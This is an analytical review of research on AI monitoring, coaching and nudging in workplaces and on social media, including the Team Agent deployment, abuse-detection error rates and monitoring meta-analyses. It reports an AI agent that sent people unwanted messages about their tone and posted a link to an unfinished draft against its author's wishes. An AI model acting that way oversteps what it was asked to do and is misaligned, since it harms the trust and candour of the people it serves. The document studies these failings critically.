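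The GitHub study shows that a tool can detect rare abuse without most of its alerts being false. If the reviewers' judgements were correct, Ministral wrongly flagged only about 0.03% of the harmless conversations. A buyer therefore needs to know how often a tool flags harmless messages like the firm's own, which can't be worked out from a vendor's claim that the tool is "98% accurate". To advises employers to ask for false positive and false negative rates, ideally with outside verification, and to check whether the tool works equally well for different protected groups.

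The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. To recommends using flags for triage, in which a person reads the flagged messages before anyone draws a conclusion. Rahman and colleagues' reviewers read their 1,874 conversations in about 16 hours, and at that pace someone could read the 1,089 flags in the example in a little over nine. A human resources department could manage that, but it would be reading 999 harmless messages that colleagues didn't write for it. Software that automatically messaged the sender after each flag would wrongly reproach senders 999 times.

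Knowing which of the model's judgements were doubtful would save time, but Ministral's stated confidence was little help. Even at the best cut-off, low confidence picked out only 14% of its mistakes. Looking for disagreement with a second language model picked out 5%. The program that the researchers trained to find mistakes caught 69%, mainly by looking for signs of rising tension or subtle criticism in the conversations. An employer who wants to catch a tool's mistakes probably needs a similar program, trained on conversations that people have labelled.

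Counting flags over a long period can also mislead. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a manager who writes 5,000 harmless messages a year will get about 50 flags, while a bully who writes little may get five. Dividing the count by the number of messages corrects for how much each person writes, but it doesn't help if the software makes the same mistake about the same person every time. Someone with a blunt style would then build up a record that looks like the recurring pattern these tools are supposed to find.

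### Reading sarcasm and mood

Team Agent's misreading of a sarcastic joke was a familiar kind of error. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on 5,080 YouTube comments in English, Arabic and Indonesian. All three struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. These models are several generations old, so current ones may well do better. But *RAM-SD* (2026), which proposes a new way to detect sarcasm, still describes language models as sensitive to prompt wording and weak on cultural nuance, even though they are the best detectors available.

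These errors are likely to affect some team members more than others. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), models perform worse on varieties such as Indian English than on varieties such as British English, especially when detecting sarcasm. In an international team, an assistant could therefore misread and report jokes from the Bangalore office more often than jokes from the London office.

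Emotions are harder to check because other people can't observe them directly. Developers usually train and test emotion detectors on labels from onlookers, who have to guess. Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social-media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had strangers and five language models label the same posts (*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 2025). They compared the labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the emotions a reader finds with the share of the reader's answers that are right. The models averaged 0.40. Strangers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

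So these 2024 models read emotions better than strangers did, but on average, only 38% of the emotions they attributed to the authors matched the authors' own labels. We also can't tell from the experiment whether a model would read Ruth's emotions better than a colleague who has shared an office with her for six years.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models trained on onlookers' labels of speech could predict how speakers rated their own *valence* (how negative or positive they felt) and *activation* (how calm or excited they felt). On the paper's scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For monologues whose speakers rated their feelings straight afterwards, the models scored about 0.3 on valence and about 0 on activation. Human onlookers did about equally badly on the same recordings, which suggests that the speakers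 showed little of what they felt.

The models did much better when the speaker talked about something personally important. One language model reached 0.8 on valence for the most important material, while scores for the least important were near 0. The same model had also rated the material's importance, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings for obvious errors. If this result carries over to written messages, an assistant is most likely to judge Ruth's mood correctly when she is furious, which is when Tom can judge it too. A dashboard that infers her mood from a month of messages about invoices would probably be much less accurate, and there are also legal limits on inferring employees' emotions.

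Hamada and Kanai mention three further problems with judging a team's mood rather than one person's: groups change size, their members don't all feel the same, and their feelings change. If half of a team is delighted by a reorganisation and the other half dreads it, their average mood is mild contentment, which nobody feels.

### Early experiments on groups

An assistant could understand a group perfectly and still fail to help it. The Sunny chatbot was one of the first attempts to improve a group's wellbeing directly. Hamada and Kanai report that it had positive effects, but they don't say how large these were or how long they lasted. Getting four willing people to send each other positive messages is also much easier than getting Ruth and Tom to do the same.

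The best-known robot experiment measured conversation. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) put 153 people into 51 groups of three, each with a small humanoid robot. The groups played 30 rounds of a game about building railway routes, in which one player's mistake made the whole team fail the round. At the end of each round, the robot either made a "vulnerable" remark, such as a personal story or a joke, made a neutral remark about the task, or said nothing.

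People in the groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of this talk was with each other, not with the robot. They also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not as more supportive. Nearly three quarters of the participants barely knew their teammates, so the robot may mainly have helped them start talking. The study didn't measure wellbeing, and the amount of talk would be a poor measure of it at work, since colleagues may also talk more when they argue.

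A robot's help may also replace some of the help that people would have given each other. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes an experiment with teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot. When the robot gave the outsider verbal support, the outsider spoke more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer of the small responses, such as "mm-hm", that show a listener is paying attention. An assistant that always draws in the quiet member of a team might likewise lead the others to stop seeing it as their job to include her, although one short experiment can't establish that.

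### A planner that rearranged people's ties

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, tested a much stronger intervention, in which software recommended who should be connected to whom. Sixteen people played 15 rounds of a game for real money. In each round, a player could cooperate, which meant paying 0.05 per connection to give each connected person 0.10, or defect and pay nothing. The group earns the most if everyone cooperates, but each player can save money by defecting while still receiving money from those who cooperate.

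After each round, a "social planner" saw the whole network and everyone's latest choice, and recommended making or breaking particular ties. The players could refuse. The planner was a neural network that the researchers had trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It began by making random recommendations, and the training gradually strengthened whatever led to more cooperation. The researchers trained it with simulated players because training with real ones would have taken far too long. They then picked one trained planner and tested it on people.

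The headline result is that 77.7% of choices in the last round were cooperative with the planner, compared with 42.8% without it. The lower figure comes from groups whose ties never changed at all. The researchers also ran two other comparisons:

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (fixed ties) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 13 | 57.0% |
| A fixed rule that clustered cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
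| The trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

About 14 points of the 35-point difference therefore appeared even when the recommendations were random. The fairest measure of what the training added is the 16.5-point gap between the planner and the fixed rule, which is still large. Only the trained planner's groups ended above the average starting level of 69.5%.

The trained planner was gentler on defectors than the fixed rule, which separated them from cooperators and so worked partly as a punishment. The planner nearly always recommended ties between cooperators and broke up ties between defectors, but early in the game it also connected many defectors with cooperators. Defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and their average earnings never fell below the cooperators'.

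It would be hard to repeat this in an office. The planner knew who had cooperated in the last round, whereas a workplace system would have to infer cooperation from messages, with the error rates described above. If it mistook Ruth's jokes for hostility, it would reduce her contact with colleagues for no good reason. Losing a connection in the game cost a player a few cents, but an employee could lose a friend or a mentor. Finally, the experiment measured cooperation, and people can cooperate while feeling miserable.

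Later work has extended the method. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to share out a common resource so that human players would keep putting something back. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) reviewed this line of research, much of it their own, in *Deep mechanism design*, and warned that using opaque algorithms to shape human interactions may have undesirable side effects, such as polarised opinions on social media. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) made the method less opaque by turning what their planner had learned into simpler rules that people can inspect, but they tested it only on simulated players.

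### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is much closer to ordinary life, because it changed real people's feeds for months. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of the five ranking algorithms described earlier, which acted on their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at once. The control group had 2,729 members, and each algorithm had between 1,312 and 1,444. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with surveys at the start, just before the US presidential election and just before the inauguration. As the researchers had announced in advance, their main analysis pooled all five algorithms:

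| Outcome | Difference from the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Affective polarization (preferring one's own party's supporters to the other's) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time per day on Facebook, Reddit and X | −0.37, −0.20 and +0.32 minutes |
| Wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, news knowledge | No significant effect |

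The fall in polarization is tiny for any one person, enough to move someone from the exact middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The researchers prefer to compare it with the national trend. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States this gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the algorithms undid around two and a half years of growth. A platform could apply the change to everyone with almost no effort, which makes a small average effect worth having, but the change is unlikely to mend a particular friendship.

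The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own side. That counts as less polarization, but it isn't clear that it improved anyone's relationships.

The polarization result could also be due to chance. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and this one passed the usual 5% significance test, which about one in twenty comparisons passes by luck. But the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and two were individually significant: adding news articles (−0.044) and raising constructive posts while pushing down insults and outrage (−0.042). Raising constructive posts alone had no significant effect.

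The decline in people's experiences is harder to interpret. The index combines four questions about the previous two weeks: whether people had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen content that was bad for the world. The researchers had planned to report meaningful connections separately, which would have been more informative about relationships. The decline came mainly from the algorithm that added news and the one that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the algorithms may have removed posts that users valued. Adding news produced the largest fall in polarization but also the worst experiences, so a platform that measured only polarization would have chosen that algorithm.

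The researchers measured wellbeing with five standard questions about whether people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. They found no effect, which is unsurprising because the extension changed feeds only on desktop computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones. The result gives platforms no basis for promoting this kind of re-ranking as a way to improve wellbeing, though it doesn't prove that feeds have no influence on wellbeing.

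Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout didn't differ noticeably between the algorithms and the control group, so it probably doesn't explain the results. But those who stayed may be unusually tolerant of having their feeds rearranged.

Some of the algorithms' judgements were unreliable. The team removed a detector of "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length, and a detector of profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. They never systematically validated the model that predicted which posts both Republicans and Democrats would value. The algorithm that relied on this model had no significant effect on polarization, and it is hard to know whether the idea was wrong or the predictions were inaccurate.

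### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, published in Science in 2025, shifted people's warmth towards the other party by 2.1 points in ten days. Stray and colleagues call this similar to their own result of 1.5 points, but their figure also includes cooling towards people's own party. The effect on warmth towards the other party was therefore larger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, even though it was shorter.

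There are several possible reasons. Piccardi and colleagues pushed down the most hostile political posts, while three of the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge mainly added or substituted other content. Piccardi and colleagues also measured people's feelings during the treatment and soon after it, when any effect should have had little time to fade. The six-month experiment is better evidence of what would happen if a platform made such a change permanent.

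Not every change to a feed helps. In earlier experiments with Meta, researchers failed to reduce polarization by showing people posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform re-ranked everyone's feed, because people would then have a reason to make their posts less hostile. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes only scattered individuals' feeds can't test it.

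### Changing the work instead

Suppose Tom keeps missing deadlines because he is covering for two colleagues whom the firm never replaced. An assistant could soften Ruth's messages to him for months without addressing the cause of their quarrel, but hiring one more person might end it. Critics of workplace wellbeing schemes often object that an employer who treats stress as a problem in individuals, or in how they talk to each other, can avoid changing the workload, staffing or management that produces it.

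Many workers report bad management. In an April 2026 Harris Poll survey of more than 1,300 US workers, cited by Human Resources Director, six in ten said they currently had a toxic boss and two thirds said they had left a job because of one. A tone coach for staff does nothing about this, but a scanner that led the firm to remove a bullying manager would count as a change in working conditions.

Programmes aimed at individuals seem to help a little. Hamada and Kanai summarise research in which mindfulness training for workers had small to moderate effects on distress, wellbeing and sleep, though the data were too limited to tell whether it affected performance. Online programmes had similar effects on wellbeing and on how effectively people worked. So the strong version of the objection, that treating individuals is useless, goes too far.

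But these findings don't automatically apply to an AI system that intervenes between colleagues. A mindfulness course teaches a skill to people who choose to attend, whereas such a system can send someone a private message about their jokes. The findings also don't show whether an employer would do more good by spending the same money on extra staff or more predictable hours. Hamada and Kanai note that working environments are associated with wellbeing, but that association doesn't settle the question, because happier people may find and keep better jobs.

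They also describe how wellbeing AI could make things worse. Administrators may introduce it to raise engagement, and people who become more engaged with their work may eventually burn out. An assistant that made Tom more willing to cover for his missing colleagues would look successful on most dashboards, even if the extra work later led him to resign.

Researchers might have learned more from the Team Agent deployment, but Qadri and colleagues joined only after the company had deployed the agent, to study how people used it. A more useful trial would randomly give some teams an assistant, give others the money it would have cost to spend on staffing or schedules, and leave the rest alone. A year later, researchers would need to ask the members of all three groups how they were doing, including those who had left.

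## How do monitoring and coaching change what people say at work?

Suppose Ruth thinks Tom's plan for the next release won't work. If she keeps quiet because an assistant reads the team's chat, she is censoring herself. If she objects, gets a private message about her tone, and words her next objection to follow its advice, she is complying with correction. If the assistant reads every channel the team uses, she has lost the places where she could talk unobserved, and may have to set up a new one before she says what she thinks.

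A *chilling effect* occurs when people say or do less because they expect others to observe or judge them. Self-censorship is one example. Correction can add to the effect, since one reproach may make an employee careful for months, and so can the loss of private places. An employer who looks only at the team's chat will struggle to tell this from real harmony, because both leave fewer arguments in the chat.

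### Team Agent's purpose and safeguards

Most earlier research on AI "teammates" put strangers together for short tasks. Qadri and colleagues instead studied members of established teams that used Team Agent. Their paper doesn't name the company where the agent was used, but all the researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, and they include the agent's main developers. Three researchers who had not worked on the agent did the interviews, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations.

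Besides its administrative work, Team Agent could coach people on their communication, give them feedback on how they dealt with colleagues, and help run discussions. Its instructions were to be friendly and sociable, so that people would treat it as a teammate and not just a tool. In five months it sent more than 11,000 responses.

The design included several safeguards:

- All members of a team signed an opt-in agreement before the agent joined it.
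- Teams could set up an allow list, so that the agent would start private conversations only with people who had agreed to them.
- Adding the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug report stopped the agent from reading it.
- A team could revoke the agent's access at any time by removing it from the chat or changing a document's permissions.

The developers also prevented the agent from using information from its private conversations in group chats. Some participants found this inconvenient because they wanted to brief the agent privately, as they would a human project manager.

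### What people valued

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17people, 11 of them software engineers, from 11 teams. They chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't. One interviewee called it a "lifesaver". People used it to catch up on long discussions, hand over routine administration and find connections between projects.

In one case, the agent helped an employee get heard. A technical lead asked it for a good design document, and it found one that the employee had posted a month earlier but that had got lost in the chat. The lead approved the document. So an agent that reads everything can sometimes give a quiet person a larger audience, at least if someone asks it a relevant question.

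A few participants wanted the agent to be blunter. One thought that a good programme manager "will call you on your BS" and that the agent should too. A manager could imagine behaving badly in the team chat when no colleague was willing to object, and thought it would be good if the agent objected. This is probably the strongest argument for coaching by software, because junior staff take a risk when they correct their manager and an agent doesn't.

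Team Agent came closest to a success of this kind when an engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel. It sent the lead a private message asking for such criticism to happen offline. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot with the group. Another participant thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour. It may have been, but the lead had been rude only to the agent, not to a colleague.

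### "Super positive all the time"

The agent handled human disagreement less well. One participant described debates in which people were just adding points of view when the agent told them that they seemed to want to talk about different things and offered to set up a meeting. Another pointed out that such an offer, though meant to ease disagreement, creates an awkward social obligation, because someone then has to decline a meeting that neither colleague wanted.

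The private message about a sarcastic joke, described earlier, "freaked" one participant out, and several others were shocked to get messages about their tone. One of them felt the "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid criticism from the agent. Correction turns into self-censorship when, after a few critical messages, employees start adjusting what they write before the agent responds. A team whose members feel obliged to be positive will also be slow to mention that a plan is failing.

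Even a fairly accurate assistant could lead people to write blander messages. If it wrongly objects to 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one mistaken objection. The sender can't predict which message that will be, so the safest response is to tone down all of them.

Participants also disagreed about whether an agent should give such feedback at all. One considered it "a manager thing". Another welcomed career advice from senior colleagues but would have strongly disliked it from any agent. Their objection concerns who has the standing to criticise them, so it would remain even if the agent never misread a joke.

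One participant compared Team Agent to "big brother". Qadri and colleagues point out that it gathered and stored data in much the same way as the email and chat systems that employees already used. People seem to have been unsettled because, unlike those systems, it took part in conversations and commented on jokes.

According to *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, an AI agent can discourage people from speaking freely, either directly, because its presence is imposing, or indirectly, by reminding them of what others might do with the information it collects. An employer could make an agent less imposing by having it comment less often. But the employer could still use whatever the agent collected, so employees would feel freer to speak even though the risk of doing so was the same.

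### Moving the conversation elsewhere

Some participants set up private chats without the agent. One team used a side channel for sensitive conversations about hiring. Another participant, who wanted to preserve a sense of autonomy, had worked to make the team's chat a place for candid conversation and felt that the agent undermined this. Someone else suspected that their team was using its chat less.

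Participants had reason to be careful even about harmless remarks. When one told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which its author didn't want anyone to see yet. The draft was in a shared folder and the agent had permission to open it, but could not judge whether to share it.

People who move to a private chat can still speak freely, but only to those they invite. A new colleague who isn't invited may never learn that half the team thinks the plan is a mistake. The agent also misses the disagreement, so any summary it writes will make the team look more united than it is.

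Some of the silence had causes other than fear. One participant described a "bystander effect" in which the agent reacted to a request for help without providing any, and colleagues didn't help because they assumed that somebody was dealing with it.

Conversations can also disappear because software removes the reason for them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workplaces where AI took over some of the coordination that managers used to do. Workers there had fewer reasons to talk to managers and to each other, and one missed these connections because there was "so much less interaction". People had also used those conversations to learn the norms of the workplace, raise concerns and repair misunderstandings. The AI's outputs were presumed correct, which made them harder to question. A #NoAgent tag would not help these workers, because they need somebody to talk to about the decisions,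 whether or not software is listening.

### How the safeguards failed

The allow list should have prevented unwanted private messages, yet one participant who complained about them couldn't remember anyone on the team "saying we accept being DM'd by it". Qadri and colleagues explain that the list depended on how a team's administrator set it up and told the others about it. The administrator may never have asked the team, or its members may have agreed to something they didn't understand. In either case, the software could have followed the list correctly and still messaged people who didn't think they had agreed to hear from it.

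The other safeguards had limits too. The #NoAgent tag works only if the writer thinks of it in time, and in a group chat it may draw attention to the message it is meant to protect. Participants with sensitive things to discuss described moving to another chat instead. Removing the agent removes it for everybody, so a member who wants it gone has to persuade the rest.

One participant felt that Team Agent was "thrust upon us", even though every member had signed the opt-in agreement. (A later section explains why employees can't easily refuse.) This affected how the participant saw everything the agent did unprompted: "It's the person who speaks the most who is least invited." Another team, which had already been experimenting with AI to write reports, treated Team Agent as one more experiment. A member of that team compared it to a puppy, not yet trustworthy but with potential.

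Qadri and colleagues conclude that people tolerated the agent's mistakes when they felt they had set the terms on which it was introduced. Otherwise, they took each mistake as confirmation that it shouldn't be there and stopped trying to make it work. Several participants said that an agent should earn its freedom to act gradually, as a new employee does. One team did this by giving the agent low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where members could correct its errors. It is plausible that a sense of control made people more tolerant, but enthusiasm could also explain part of the pattern, since people who like trying out AI are more likely both to invite an agent and to forgive its mistakes.

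Interviews at a single company can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers sought out people with strong and differing opinions, so the percentage who complained would be misleading. Four of the 17 interviewees had used the agent for only a week, and all of them worked at a company where staff are unusually willing to try new AI. They reported what they had felt and noticed, but nobody measured whether teams became less candid or used their chats less. Comparing the number of messages before and after the agent arrived would be a simple start, though it would miss people who write just as much but reveal less. The developers' involvement is less of a worry than usual, because it would be more likely to produce a flattering account than a critical one like this.

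### Monitoring, stress and performance

Researchers have studied older forms of electronic monitoring in much larger samples. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined results from 70 independent samples. They expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

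| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time or mistreating colleagues | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These relationships are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress between people. Siegel and colleagues argue that the effects still matter because many employees are monitored for hours a day over many years. That is reasonable, though the effects could also fade as people get used to being monitored.

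The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies, as expected, since students in an hour-long experiment have no job to lose. The correlation was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. This difference may show only that monitoring is more stressful in real jobs, rather than that coaching adds stress, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from the field.

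Some studies are more favourable to monitoring. In the field studies reported in *The Invisible Eye?*, more frequent electronic assessment was associated with better call quality. The review *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* found mixed effects on motivation, with the clearest benefits for simple and repetitive tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* found that employees had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance.

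It makes sense that monitoring works best where an employer can define and count good performance. Telling Tom that his plan won't work is different, because a useful message may lower the team's positivity score. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) studied a situation closer to Ruth's. They surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, including recording chats and phone calls, was associated with lower job satisfaction and less emotional commitment to the employer.

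Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined date from 2009 or earlier, and field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centres. Their analysis didn't measure candour. Stress makes a chilling effect more likely, but stressed employees may still speak up.

Newer research on AI has similar findings. For *When resilience backfires*, Chu and Chu (2026) surveyed 482 managers in Chinese manufacturing in three waves. Those who reported more AI surveillance felt less autonomous and more distressed. Surprisingly, the link between surveillance and distress was stronger among more resilient managers. Chu and Chu suggest that these managers treat constant assessment as a challenge and hold themselves to even stricter standards than the system does. If this is right, resilience training could make the problem worse. But a survey can't show that surveillance caused the distress, and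 the managers may have been cautious about what they reported because their firms' human resources departments helped to recruit them.

### Does it matter that the observer is an algorithm?

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In the first, 107 people recalled one occasion when an AI system had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomous under the AI and more eager to resist it, for example by gaming the system or avoiding it.

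The next two experiments measured what people produced. In one, 157 students met in groups on Zoom to invent themes for a theme park, believing that either an AI or a research assistant was monitoring them. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone, listing attractions for part of the park. Those in the AI condition averaged 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 in the human condition. When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of the other group.

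The "AI" was only a Zoom account that the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed", so the students were reacting to their beliefs about AI, not to worse judgements by a machine. In the first version, the research assistant had also left the room and come back to deliver the message aloud, which might have explained the difference. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people. This time, both observers stayed present as Zoom feeds without video, and both sent written messages. The gap narrowed but remained, at 6.2 ideas compared with 7.7.

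The paper interprets the missing ideas as resistance to a loss of autonomy. However, how autonomous people felt didn't statistically explain how many ideas they produced. Some students may have held back ideas they expected an algorithm to misjudge, while others may have been annoyed or distracted. The experiments also had no unmonitored group, so they show that people react worse to an algorithm than to a human observer, but not how much people would have produced if left alone.

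The fourth experiment is more encouraging for coaching. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales, with either an algorithm or a person analysing some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate performance, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm (2.5 on a seven-point scale) than under the person (2.9). When the purpose was to help them develop, the scores did not differ significantly (3.2 under the algorithm and 3.0 under the person). People also felt less inclined to quit when the purpose was developmental.

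Team Agent's coaching was also meant to help employees develop, but some still felt they were under surveillance. One likely reason is that people in an imaginary job have only the experimenter's description of the system's purpose, while real employees judge its purpose by what it does and what they think their employer might do with the data. The subject matter also differs, since advice on a sales call concerns a skill the company pays for, while a comment on a joke concerns how someone gets on with colleagues. Even with a helpful purpose, the average autonomy score was below the middle of the scale.

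### What employees expect to happen

Doubt about the stated purpose is prominent in the interviews that Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, held with 33 people from 12 organisations. A third of them influenced decisions about workplace technology, for example in human resources or legal departments. Another third built AI systems, and the rest were workers whose data such systems would collect. The researchers showed them four storyboards about passive sensing of working hours, emails, emotions and productivity, each with a happy ending. The interviewees expected both benefits and harms:

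| | Benefits | Harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Organisation** | Finding the causes of poor wellbeing; evidence for hiring more staff; checks on biased managers | Using the data for profit or publicity; avoiding deeper reforms; less open communication |
| **Relationships** | Easier conversations with managers about wellbeing | Unfair treatment by managers; unhealthy competition; damage to a worker's professional image |
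| **Individual** | Early warning of overwork; help in keeping to one's own working habits | Offensive or useless advice; a system that contradicts how people say they feel |

Some interviewees thought that sensing would help people speak up. One worker came from a culture where raising certain problems with a manager is shameful, and she thought an app that raised them for her would be "half the battle". Another imagined a manager using overtime data to argue for an extra post. The workplace already discourages people like them from speaking up, and a system that shares the right information could make it easier.

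Others expected to become more guarded. One worker thought people would be more self-conscious if they knew software was analysing their messages. Someone in a legal role warned that unwanted data sharing, even to support wellbeing, could constrain communication with managers. A third worker imagined a manager who sees that she is busy and so doesn't give her a new project she really wants. This would be well-meant paternalism, and a worker who expected it would have a reason to hide her overtime, which would defeat the purpose of measuring it.

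Several interviewees objected to software telling them how they were doing. One imagined an AI warning her that she might be struggling when she knew she was doing well, and said it would feel like gaslighting. Another found the idea patronising. Software could also give bad advice because it didn't know the reason for someone's behaviour. An AI builder noted that some women in India stay late at work to avoid an unhappy home, so a friendly suggestion to leave on time could make matters worse.

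These findings concern imagined systems. The interviewers showed a list of possible harms to anyone who couldn't think of a concern, which may have prompted some of the fears, while the happy endings may have made people too optimistic. Almost nine in ten participants worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, and none represented warehouse or restaurant staff. Still, people decide what to write in a work chat based on what they expect to happen to it, so even inaccurate expectations can change their behaviour.

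### Deterring bullies

A defender of monitoring might reply that it is meant to constrain some speech. A manager who humiliates a junior colleague in private messages should worry about getting caught. This reply is right in principle, because bullying harms someone else. Stopping it can also let people speak more freely overall, because nobody in the team may dare to contradict the bully until someone intervenes. One of Kawakami and colleagues' interviewees thought that employees had no effective way to raise concerns about their managers with anyone more senior. Software that detected the abuse could help people who can't safely complain.

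There is little evidence that monitoring in general deters misconduct. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more counterproductive behaviour where there was more monitoring (see the table of correlations above). This may be because employees retaliate when they feel distrusted, or because employers monitor more closely where they already have problems. The measure includes web browsing at work and other kinds of deviance, so the result doesn't show that monitoring fails to deter bullying in particular. But employers can't assume that it works, especially since bullies can switch from monitored chat to talking in person.

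Deterrence also depends on people knowing what to avoid. A rule such as "Don't threaten or repeatedly humiliate colleagues" makes it fairly clear which messages a manager shouldn't send, and leaves everyone free to argue, complain and make bad jokes. "Keep communication healthy" is too vague to do either. If employees can't tell where the limit is, cautious ones will hold back much that is allowed, while a confident bully may not notice that the rule applies to him. Having people triage the flags would also help, because employees have less reason to believe that avoiding abuse will keep them out of trouble if harmless messages are punished too.

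Systems that infer emotions can affect more than abusive messages. Ren, Qu and Sun (2026), in *Human-centered digital ecosystem*, warn that healthcare workers may feel compelled to display whatever feelings an algorithm classifies as acceptable. This is an argument rather than a finding, but the participant who felt obliged to be "super positive" described something similar. A demand for positivity affects every message, including an exhausted nurse's warning that the ward is unsafe, while a ban on threats affects only the few messages that someone might have wanted to make threatening.

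The scoping review *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* notes that employers can program AI to influence workers in ways that promote management's goals. A detector of "toxic" messages could therefore discourage complaints about pay or staffing, particularly if managers choose the examples that define toxicity.

The case for deterrence is strongest when the employer targets a narrow class of serious harms, applies the rule to managers as well as staff, and explains it in advance. Employees also need somewhere to talk unobserved. People who suspect a manager is bullying them often need to compare experiences before they make an accusation. If they can do this only in channels that the firm's software monitors, they may decide not to, which would leave the manager with less to fear.

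## When does a nudge on social media bypass a person's own judgement?

Outside work, Ruth argues about politics with her brother Mark on a social network. Suppose that when she types a hostile reply to him, the platform asks if she wants to reconsider. The next day, it suggests that she add Mark's new girlfriend as a friend. It also adjusts its *feed ranking*, the automatic choice and ordering of the posts she sees, so that Mark's angriest posts appear too far down for her to reach on most days.

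None of the three interventions removes an option. Ruth can still send the reply, ignore the suggestion, or read everything Mark has posted. The interventions are therefore nudges, and defenders of nudging think that keeping every option available makes them fairly harmless. Critics reply that someone can still lose control of the choice.

### Libertarian paternalism

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that institutions may steer people towards choices that will make them better off, as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. This is paternalism on their definition because it tries to influence people for their own good, and the freedom to opt out makes it libertarian.

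Their main example is the workplace pension. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when an employer enrolled staff automatically and let them opt out, instead of asking them to fill in a form to join. The default also steered people towards an unusual choice. Most new employees stayed at the employer's preset contribution rate of 3%, which fewer than 1% of earlier employees had chosen.

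Sunstein and Thaler think it is plainly false that people nearly always choose what is best for them. In an experiment by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees compared the projected retirement income from their own investments with that from their colleagues' median portfolio, without knowing which was which. Only 20% preferred their own. But Sunstein and Thaler expect people to choose better when they have experience and good information. Few employees understand investment funds, but Ruth has known Mark all his life, so the case for steering her is much weaker.

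The prompt may be meant to spare Mark an insult rather than to help Ruth. In that case, the platform is practising what Sunstein and Thaler call *libertarian benevolence*, which uses the same techniques to help vulnerable third parties.

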